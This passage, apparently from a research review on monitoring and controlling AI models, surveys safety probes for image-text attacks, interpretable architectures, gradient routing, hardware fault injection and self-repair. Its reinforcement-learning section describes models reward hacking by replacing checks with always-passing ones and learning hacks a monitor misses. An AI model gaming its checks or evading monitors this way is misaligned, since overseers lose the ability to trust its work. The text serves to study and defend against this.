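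A probe after fusion reads activations that contain both inputs, but it can repeat the model's mistakes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues trained a probe on the true labels of their pairs and applied it to the final token. At the last layer, it separated safe from unsafe image pairs with scores of 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for the model's own verdict. Such a probe can flag danger before the model answers, but it adds little accuracy. It should do better against attacks like those that Liao and colleagues studied, where the middle layers represent the danger but the model fails to act on it. For a hazard like the cracked helmet, a monitor would have to read the earlier visual tokens or ask the model directly whether the helmet is damaged. The model could often answer that question correctly, but this approach requires someone to know in advance what to ask.

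An output check has the advantage of examining the advice the user would get. When asked about a picture of a damaged helmet, Gemma 3 said the helmet "would be a good choice". That sentence is harmless on its own, so a checker that reads only the text will pass it. A checker that also receives the image has to make the connection between image and text that Gemma 3 missed.

Wang and colleagues used more obvious attacks to compare their probe with two defences that check and rewrite the model's response. On one benchmark, 28% to 65% of attacks got past the response checks, while at most 1.3% got past the probe. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on a few examples from the same benchmark. The researchers also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if a rewrite had made it harmless.

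The most promising way to catch dangerous combinations of image and text is therefore to check both together before the model answers, using specific questions about what the image shows. An output check that has access to the image is a useful second layer. No test has yet compared all these checks on the same dangerous combinations.

### The effect of fusion itself

None of this shows whether one fusion design is safer or easier to monitor than another, because the models also differ in training data, size and safety training, and almost all of them are joined-token models.

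Three papers have compared fusion designs under matched training, but none of them measured safety. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the training loss of native models and models with a separate image encoder, for example at 1.63 and 1.75 billion parameters. The native models gained an advantage as the share of documents that mix text and images rose. *FuseLIP* (2025) made a controlled comparison of models that turn images and text into vectors for tasks such as search. *Feature Alignment Determines Fusion Strategy* (2026) compared cross-attention with joining the inputs on classification tasks.

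Nobody appears to have isolated how the method of combining images and text affects where a safety judgement forms. A direct test would be to train a joined-token, a cross-attention and a native model with the same data and safety training, then trace the same image-text pairs through each. The cross-attention model would be especially informative because image information enters it at only a few known points. If information about the hazards it misses were lost at those points, an overseer could monitor them instead of searching every layer.

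## Training models to be readable or to keep functions separate

An overseer who monitors an ordinary model has to search it for useful signals, which training can erase, as it did in some of the Pythia models. Developers can instead train a model to have the structure a monitor needs. Some methods make every part of the model easier to read. Others leave most of the model unchanged but put a chosen capability or behaviour in a separate part, which an overseer can watch or remove.

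### Holding most weights at zero

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so tracing what affects it means following thousands of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while removing most of these connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

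They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. The search treats each neuron, and each channel of an attention head or of the residual stream, as a node with its own switch:

1. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text.
2. An optimiser adjusts the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.
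3. The nodes still on, and the nonzero weights between them, form the circuit.

For the same error on a task, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The circuits could do the tasks with everything else frozen, though this is partly because the search selects for circuits that can. Freezing only the circuit, which is a more independent check, severely damaged performance.

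The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string.

Knowing a mechanism in this much detail can reveal where it will fail. To judge how deeply a list is nested, one model averages a bracket signal over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets. Both this model and dense models of similar ability made that mistake.

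Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Wider models balance ability and readability better, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

A sparse model could still serve as a readable stand-in for a dense one. The team trained some sparse models alongside a dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong quote. They suggest building stand-ins for narrow but important behaviours such as deception or refusal, but their tests so far cover only details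 of Python syntax.

### Does the circuit show what the model does?

The essay *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the experiment on models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search could also produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of cases right. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

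Another test used sentences about two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Many of the extracted circuits failed almost completely on those sentences. An overseer who monitored one of these circuits would be watching a computation that the model doesn't depend on.

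These results count against the search method, not sparse training. They may also overstate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because the search in the essay set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average. This produced smaller circuits that, by the essay's own account, may be less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed. In a comparison of two models with the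 same design and training text, the share was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make weights more readable, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short rule that passed.

### Directing what a model learns into chosen weights

*Gradient routing* trains a model to learn a chosen subject mainly in a chosen set of weights, rather than making the whole model readable. It does this by blocking some of the gradients that update the weights, depending on the training text.

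Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In one experiment, they directed learning about the word "California" into a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Adding a number to the dimension's value made the model write about California. An overseer who trains a model this way knows in advance where to read or change a concept.

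A later version, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for a subject that developers may want to remove. The training rule depends on the label of each text:

| Label | Reserved part while the model reads the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Other subjects | Off | All except the reserved part |
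| No label | On | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row teaches the rest of the model to work without those weights.

Developers could delete the restricted texts before training, but they would miss some. Gradient routing can help with the missed texts through an effect called *absorption*. Suppose a model's output is the sum of an ordinary weight $r$ and a reserved weight $f$, both starting at 0, and the correct output for texts about viruses is 1. If labelled texts come first, only $f$ changes, and it rises to 1. An unlabelled text about viruses then produces no error, so $r$ stays at 0, and deleting $f$ removes all the knowledge. If unlabelled texts come first, $r$ and $f$ each rise to 0.5, and deleting $f$ removes only half the knowledge. Real training mixes the two kinds of text, so developers have to measure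 how much knowledge ends up in the ordinary weights.

### How much leaks when labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. The method also made the model slightly worse at English.

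Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, and articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The resulting model performed worse on biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse even than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also performed slightly worse on general text, which they equate to losing about 5% of the training compute.

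*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer. A text on virology runs through both the shared weights and the virology module. Every batch of such texts trains the module, but only a chosen fraction also trains the shared weights. General texts train the shared weights, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the modules don't disturb ordinary performance. The developer can then offer versions of one model with different modules enabled.

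The team trained models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored a model on a subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model reached the same loss. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It took one training run instead of the five required for filtering, and added at most 10% to the feed-forward weights in use. Missing labels hurt GRAM much less than they hurt filtering. When half the data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better).

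### Separating behaviour during reinforcement learning

Monitors can also supply the labels. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn a high reward in ways developers didn't intend, which is known as *reward hacking*. A developer can lower the reward whenever a monitor flags a hack, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor only to decide which weights to update, and leave the reward unchanged.

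GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor flags an answer, only the discard set learns from it, at double strength. Both sets learn from other answers. In between, the model trains on separate tasks with only the keep set switched on. Since the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the model gets no extra reward for fooling it.

The main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return a solution and the code that checked it. The monitor could detect only one hack, replacing the check with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that hack but learned to delete one of the puzzle's rules from the check in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of answers during training, and deleting the discard set cut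 hacking of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

No undetected hacks emerged during training, so this result doesn't show that the discard set absorbed them. The detectable hack already earned full reward, which left little pressure to learn another. Six toy environments provide a better test, because a much smaller model learned both kinds of hack in them. Deleting the discard set removed more of these hacks than any other method did. The resulting model often performed worse on the intended task than one trained with penalties, perhaps because some of the useful skill was in the discarded neurons.

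An experiment with Qwen3-32B suggests that this training does more than separate functions. The researchers trained the model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and flagged only a fifth of the sessions with hacks. After they deleted the discard set, the model hacked none of 99 new tasks even when the prompt told it to, while the original model hacked about 30%. The discard set's neurons weren't in the original model, so deleting them can't by itself push hacking below the original rate. The keep set must have learned something that suppresses hacking. This was a single training run, and most methods had similarly low rates when the prompt didn't tell the model to hack.

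### Experts designed to be readable

Mixture-of-experts models already divide their computation into parts, and some developers have tried to make those parts more readable. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, made two changes in a design called MoE-X. The experts use the ReLU function, which leaves most of their neurons inactive. The router also favours experts that it expects to have few active neurons. For an expert with $D$ neurons, it estimates the number as

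$$D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated mean and spread of the neurons' inputs and $\Phi$ gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a value. This avoids having to run every expert to find out.

The team trained models on records of chess games, where neurons can be checked against the actual board position. Coverage is the accuracy (F1) of the best single neuron for each fact about the board, averaged over the facts. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

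| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from using any mixture of experts instead of a dense model. The experts also have four times as many neurons in total as the dense model, which favours them in a search for the best neuron. The gain in reconstruction over an ordinary mixture of experts came mainly from ReLU, which alone raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only 0.011.

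Making MoE-X readable had little effect on its performance. On a standard set of web text, the smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size. The larger version did slightly better than its counterpart, with 14.8 compared with 15.4.

*Monet* takes specialisation much further, with 262,144 tiny experts per layer, but it scored below the dense model on both measures of readability. Yang and colleagues suspect that the experts can't work independently because of the way *Monet* combines them. A design meant to be readable therefore needs the same testing as any other. Herbst and colleagues argue that ordinary experts already have the properties such designs are meant to produce, though their comparison had the weaknesses described earlier.

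### How far the separation holds

A separate part is most useful for oversight if it contains the whole function and stays separate as the model is trained further and made larger. It also matters what happens when that part fails. The studies tested different pieces of this:

| Study | Does the part hold the whole function? | Further training | Size of models | Effect of deleting the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
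| Gao and colleagues | Tested on simple tasks | Not tested | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Severe loss on the task |
| Cloud and colleagues | Tested by deletion | Retrained on the removed subject | Up to 0.7 billion | Subject lost, with general damage |
| Shilov and colleagues | Measured leakage | Retrained on the removed subject | 8 to 254 million | Subject lost, with a small general cost |
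| Roland and colleagues | Compared with filtering | Retrained on the removed subjects | 50 million to 5 billion | Subject lost, with a small general cost |
| Ward and colleagues | Tested by deletion | Not tested | 135 million to 32 billion | Hacking nearly gone |
| Yang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Two sizes on ordinary text | Not tested |

The separated part doesn't hold everything the function needs. In an experiment by Roland and colleagues on children's stories, a model with one topic's module removed still scored 0.61 on that topic, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Predicting such text takes much general knowledge of language, which stays in the shared weights. The same applies to subjects that overlap. Virology draws on general biology, so a monitor that reads only the virology module could miss a harmful answer that the model puts together from that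 broader knowledge.

Deletion can also do more damage than intended. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the virology neurons from their largest model, its loss rose by 1.69 on virology and by 1.94 on general text. The damage became greater on virology than on general text only after a short round of repair. After this repair and retraining on two virology examples, the model's loss was 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on general text.

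Retraining on the removed subject tests whether the knowledge is gone or merely hidden. The Wikipedia model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with a conventional unlearning method, which tries to suppress knowledge after training, needed only 50. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM also resisted retraining much better than unlearning did. However, their tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a determined attacker with more data to recover some of the capability.

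These tests start after the part has been deleted. A developer who wants to keep the part and monitor it needs to know whether it stays separate during later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues list this as unknown. Ordinary training doesn't block any gradients, so it could spread the function into the shared weights.

The evidence on how gradient routing scales is encouraging. Leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues increased their models from 8 to 64 million parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened. But the GRAM team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest model had an unexpected result on the subject it kept.

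Each method that deletes a part first has to create a component whose loss removes the function. This is intended for a dangerous capability, since damage to the component makes the model safer. Partial damage may have a partial effect. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module up from zero to full strength, the capability came back while general performance stayed the same. If the component held a safeguard such as refusal, damage would make the model less safe, and anyone able to edit the weights would know exactly what to delete. None of these studies put a safeguard in a separate part, so they don't show how fragile one would be.

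These studies also provide more evidence about removal than about monitoring. Cloud and colleagues proposed using strong activity in a separated module as an alarm that the model is using a restricted capability, but none of the studies reports how often such an alarm would be right. A direct test would compare the alarm with an ordinary probe on the residual stream, using requests that resemble both the labelled and unlabelled training data. If the alarm worked only on requests resembling the labelled data, the module could still be useful for removing a capability, but a monitor would also need to read the rest of the model.

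## What injected hardware faults show about fragile components

A hardware fault can damage any part of a model, whereas developers who delete a component choose what to remove. Radiation, low voltage or ageing circuits can cause a *bit flip*, which changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In *fault injection*, researchers deliberately flip bits in a running system to measure which errors matter. They usually pick the bits at random, so over many trials they learn how well different parts of a model tolerate errors.

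### Ideas from reliability engineering

A fault doesn't always cause a failure. *PHOENIX* (2026), a system that keeps training runs going after failures, distinguishes three outcomes once a fault reaches the software. The output may stay correct (*fault masking*), it may be wrong without warning (*silent data corruption*), or the program may crash. Silent data corruption is the worst of these for oversight because people are less likely to notice it than a crash.

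A *single point of failure* is a part whose loss brings down the whole system. The usual remedy is *redundancy*, or extra parts that can do the same job. If two copies each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together only 0.01% of the time. But copies often share a power supply, a program or an input, and a fault there can disable both, which is called a *common-cause failure*. If one in ten failures of each copy comes from a shared cause, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as when failures are independent.

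A probe and the behaviour it monitors both depend on the residual stream, so a single error in an early layer could make the model comply with a harmful request and also make the probe miss it.

Limiting how far a fault can spread can reduce common-cause failures. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) does this for the machines that run mixture-of-experts models. When one worker stops, the others keep going, which cuts stalls by a factor of up to 160 to 213 compared with existing systems. Tarragon does not address machines that return wrong numbers.

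*Selective protection* means adding checks or spare copies only to the parts whose faults do the most harm. This saves a lot of overhead compared with protecting every part, but only if a few parts cause most of the harm.

### How one flipped bit spreads

The damage depends first on which bit flips. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called float16, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by $2^{16}$ and gives 32,768. Another common format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A single flip can't change an 8-bit integer by more than half its range. This is probably why Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found that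 compressed 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model kept nearly all their accuracy under faults that hurt the bfloat16 version.

It also matters whether the flip hits a weight or an activation. Consider a layer that computes $Y = AW$, where each row of $A$ holds the activations of one token. An error of size $\delta$ in one number has these effects:

$$\text{in the weight } W_{ij}:\ \ \Delta Y_{tj} = A_{ti}\,\delta \ \text{ for every token } t,$$
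$$\text{in the activation } A_{ti}:\ \ \Delta Y_{tj} = \delta\, W_{ij} \ \text{ for every output } j.$$

A wrong weight changes one output for every token, and the next layer spreads the error to all its outputs. A wrong activation changes many outputs, but only for one token until attention carries the error to other tokens. The weight stays wrong until it is reloaded, while the activation disappears after one pass, though its effects can remain in the attention cache.

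Sun and colleagues ran more than 13 million fault injections and found that weight faults did more harm on average than activation faults. The worst case was a 13% loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems. Most of the wrong answers in that test were fluent text with a mistake in it, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, which an overseer looking for gibberish would miss. Repeated or meaningless words appeared in up to 13.28% of outputs after weight faults, but in only about 1% after activation faults.

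### Thirteen tasks, one flip at a time

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested where in a model a flipped bit does the most harm. They used three dense models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. The 13 tasks covered reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and code. They ran ten trials per question, flipping one bit at a random place in each trial. The models always chose the most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the flipped bit.

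The average losses were small, at most 4.2 percentage points on a multiple-choice task and 5.0 on a code-writing task across the three models. Timing made a large difference. In multiple-choice tasks, the first token usually contains the answer, so faults after it hardly mattered. Activation faults during that token did the most harm. On ARC, a set of science questions, they lowered Phi's accuracy from 85.20% to 81.76%, while weight faults then lowered it only to 84.34%. In longer answers, a few tokens were critical. On one mathematics problem, accuracy stayed near 100% for faults at most of the steps tested but fell by up to 10% at two of them.

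Error-correcting memory repairs many single flips, so the team also flipped two bits in the same weight. Phi averaged about 65.5% over the 13 tasks without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two, so the second flip more than doubled the drop.

Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of a small model, OPT-125M, using 500 different random seeds. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most runs, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers then searched for single bits that could cause such a collapse alone, and confirmed that some exist even in a model with millions of spare parameters.

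### Layers, components and stored context

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whichever early or middle layer they injected faults into, but lower when the faults were in the last three or four layers. For Phi on ARC, accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in the first 29 layers, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in the last three. Early faults lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and faults in the last layers lowered it by about 5. Huang and colleagues argue that later layers partly correct an error, and that an error near the end leaves too few layers to do so.

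The differences between components were larger. The most fragile component in the last layer was the *down projection*, which compresses the feed-forward part's many neurons back to the size of the residual stream. The table gives accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with activation faults during the first token. The two columns of faults are only roughly comparable because the component tests kept the bit position fixed.

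| Model | No fault | Fault at a random place | Fault in the last down projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 79.35% | 76.78% |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 77.75% | 72.13% |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 81.30% | 74.58% |

The most robust component was the *up projection*, which expands the vector before the neurons. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that expanding a vector dilutes an error and shrinking it concentrates the error. This explanation is doubtful because they flip a bit in a projection's output, so an error in the down projection appears only after the vector has been shrunk. A simpler explanation is that the down projection's output goes directly into the residual stream, which feeds every later part of the model. An error in the up projection first passes through the down projection's weights, which are usually far smaller than 1.

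Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this reading in *ReaLM*. In OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, the down projection was again among the most fragile components, but so was attention's output projection, whose output has as many dimensions as its input in these models. Both components write to the residual stream, and Xie and colleagues blame the normalization (rescaling) step that follows. If a token's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) and a fault turns the first value into 1,000, normalization divides by the root mean square, about 500, and gives (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). This makes the error small but almost erases the other three values.

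This helps to reconcile two findings about normalization that seem to conflict. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found that it was the least fragile component they tested. They were measuring errors that arise inside the normalization step, whereas Xie and colleagues were measuring what the step does to errors that arrive from elsewhere. (Part of the contrast in *ReaLM* also comes from number formats. The outputs of some robust components went back to 8-bit integers, which capped the error, while the attention output projection's did not.)

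Chai and colleagues injected faults into the instructions that a graphics processor executes, a method that also captures crashes. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. One fault caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. When a fault altered the output of an attention or feed-forward part, the final answer changed about 3% to 6% of the time. In one model, this rate was above 18% for the output head, the matrix that scores the vocabulary. No later layer can correct an error there, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues for the last layers.

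On layers, however, the three studies disagree:

| Study | Most fragile layers | How the researchers injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The last three or four | One flip in an activation during the first token |
| Xie and colleagues | Earlier ones | Many flips in a high bit, across all components of a layer |
| Chai and colleagues | Different in each model | One flip in a processor instruction |

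In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, Chai and colleagues measured an error rate close to 30% for the first layer and low rates for the middle and later ones. The intensity of the damage may explain part of the disagreement. Later layers might correct one small error but spread a large group of errors, which would make early faults the worst. Nobody has tested this by running one model under all three methods. Until someone does, an overseer can't assume that a probe in the middle of a model is in a safe place.

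Huang and colleagues also flipped bits directly in the attention cache, which holds the model's stored context. This lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi. But the effect seemed to vary a great deal between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. The researchers suggest that some layers store more important context than others.

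The gap between those two numbers may be noise. They match 99 and 88 correct answers out of 120, and if the sample was that small, the gap is less than two standard errors. Among 32 layers, one gap that large could also appear by chance. The tests of bit positions look noisy too, because accuracy on BoolQ was 92.89% with flips at one position, well above the 84.00% without any fault. Even so, the 62.79% accuracy with flips in the top exponent bit is low enough to stand out.

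### Do idle experts protect a model?

To test the effect of architecture, Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini, a dense model, with Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. Weight faults during prefill (when the model reads the prompt) lowered accuracy on ARC from 85.20% to 83.82% in the dense model and from 90.43% to 89.77% in the mixture-of-experts model. The table gives these and the other losses in percentage points.

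| Task and stage | Weight fault, dense | Weight fault, experts | Activation fault, dense | Activation fault, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | 1.38 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| ARC, first token | 0.86 | 0.42 | 3.44 | 2.59 |
| BoolQ, prefill | 2.33 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| BoolQ, first token | 0.89 | 0.79 | 4.65 | 3.87 |

Weight faults did less damage to the mixture-of-experts model in all four comparisons, though the difference was small in one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to masking. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on these tasks, and a flipped weight in an idle expert changes nothing. Activation faults showed no consistent pattern. Activations exist only where the model is computing, so idle experts can't mask faults in them.

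The two models also differ in size, with 3.8 and 41.9 billion parameters, and the larger one was more accurate to begin with, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having experts. Each trial contained exactly one flip, but if every stored bit is equally likely to flip, the larger model would have 11 times as many flips in the same period. Even if each flip did half as much harm, the total harm would be more than five times as great. Storing idle experts therefore doesn't make the model as a whole safer from flips, even though it makes a given flip less dangerous.

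Sun and colleagues got a different result with a model of eight experts, two of which process each token. The model was slightly more fragile than a related dense model on multiple-choice tasks, but more robust on translation and question answering. The fault is masked only if no token in the prompt uses the damaged expert. If tokens are spread evenly and each uses a quarter of the experts, the chance that 20 tokens all miss a particular expert is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Once a token uses the damaged expert, the error spreads through attention and changes the choice of experts in later layers. When the model writes a long answer, each new token may be processed without the damaged expert, which may be why the fault did less harm on the longer tasks.

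Huang and colleagues report that a single error in the router can change which experts run and severely damage performance. The router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, so random flips rarely hit it, and an average over random flips barely reflects its fragility. Even if every flip in the router reduced accuracy from 90% to zero, those flips would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average drop in accuracy.

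Sun and colleagues injected faults into routers alone, flipping two bits in one weight while the model translated German into English. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials. The translation changed in about half of those, or 37% of all trials, but average quality scores fell by only about 2%. So router faults can be severe but typically aren't, at least for translation. One enlarged router weight may send many tokens to the wrong expert, but that expert may still produce acceptable output.

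These faults could affect a monitor more than they affected the translation. Most of them changed which experts ran, and in more than half of those cases the output stayed exactly the same. A probe on an expert that no longer received tokens would have had no activations to read, while the output looked normal.

### Protecting only the parts that matter

If damage comes mostly from a few components, engineers can concentrate protection there. Huang and colleagues tested this with checksums, which verify a matrix multiplication by comparing two sums. For $Y = AW$, adding up the rows before or after multiplying should give the same result:

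$$(\mathbf{1}^\top A)\,W = \mathbf{1}^\top Y.$$

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 11 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by $W$ gives (16, 6), which matches the column sums of $Y$. If a bit flip turns the 4 in $Y$ into a 6, the column sums of $Y$ become (16, 8), which no longer match, so the system repeats the calculation.

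The team put checksums only on projections that shrink a vector or keep its size, such as the down projection and attention's output projection. These account for 31% to 32% of the matrix work, but protecting them recovered between 80% and 90% of the accuracy lost to faults, compared with the 31% to 32% expected if harm were spread evenly over that work. The team estimated the overhead from the number of operations and did not measure running time.

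This check can't detect a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication, because both sides of the equation use the same stored weights and the two sums still agree. Detecting that error requires a checksum saved while the weights were known to be correct.

*ReaLM* saves more energy by ignoring harmless errors and repeating a multiplication only when enough large errors occur together. In one component of OPT-1.3B, run at a voltage low enough to cause errors, this cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used 23% less energy than earlier methods. The saving was only about 3% for the two most fragile components, because few of their errors are safe to ignore.

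Another defence, from Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, protects the exponent bits and adds extra training. Huang and colleagues tried running only the down projections in 8-bit integers. Phi's accuracy on ARC rose from 81.76% to 83.01% under faults, but fell from 85.20% to 84.39% without them. By these figures, the change would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of answers suffered a fault.

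The most instructive defence generates the first token twice and starts again if the two copies differ. This caught 82% of harmful faults and delayed the first token by only 3%. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the stored context, which both attempts read, so both produced the same wrong token. This is a common-cause failure, and two monitors that read the same damaged activations could also fail together.

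A router is well suited to selective protection. Two spare copies of a component with under 0.1% of the parameters would add less than 0.2% to the model's size, and a majority vote could then correct a flip in any one copy. The same is true of any small component that carries a safety function. Concentrating the function makes it easier to break, but guarding it against random faults then takes far fewer resources. Spare copies offer little protection against an attacker who can edit all of them.

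### Self-repair, and why ablation can mislead

Models also limit some damage without added protection. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences. In the middle layers, later parts of the model made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the expected word's score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, also lowered it less.

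Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

The logit is the model's score for the correct next token, and DE is the *direct effect*, the amount the head's own output adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Part of it was a side effect of normalization. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, so the final rescaling divides by a smaller number and raises the remaining scores.

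Self-repair is good for robustness but makes ablation an unreliable measure of importance. In GPT-2 small, three heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. This small drop understates their importance because eight other heads compensate for their loss. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

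Gong and colleagues search for such backups by ablating each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$. The score of a component $u$ is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the output probabilities change. A backup has a small effect alone and a large one after $S$ has gone, whereas an irrelevant component has a small effect both times. The score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time. The best method that looked only at the intact model managed 67%.

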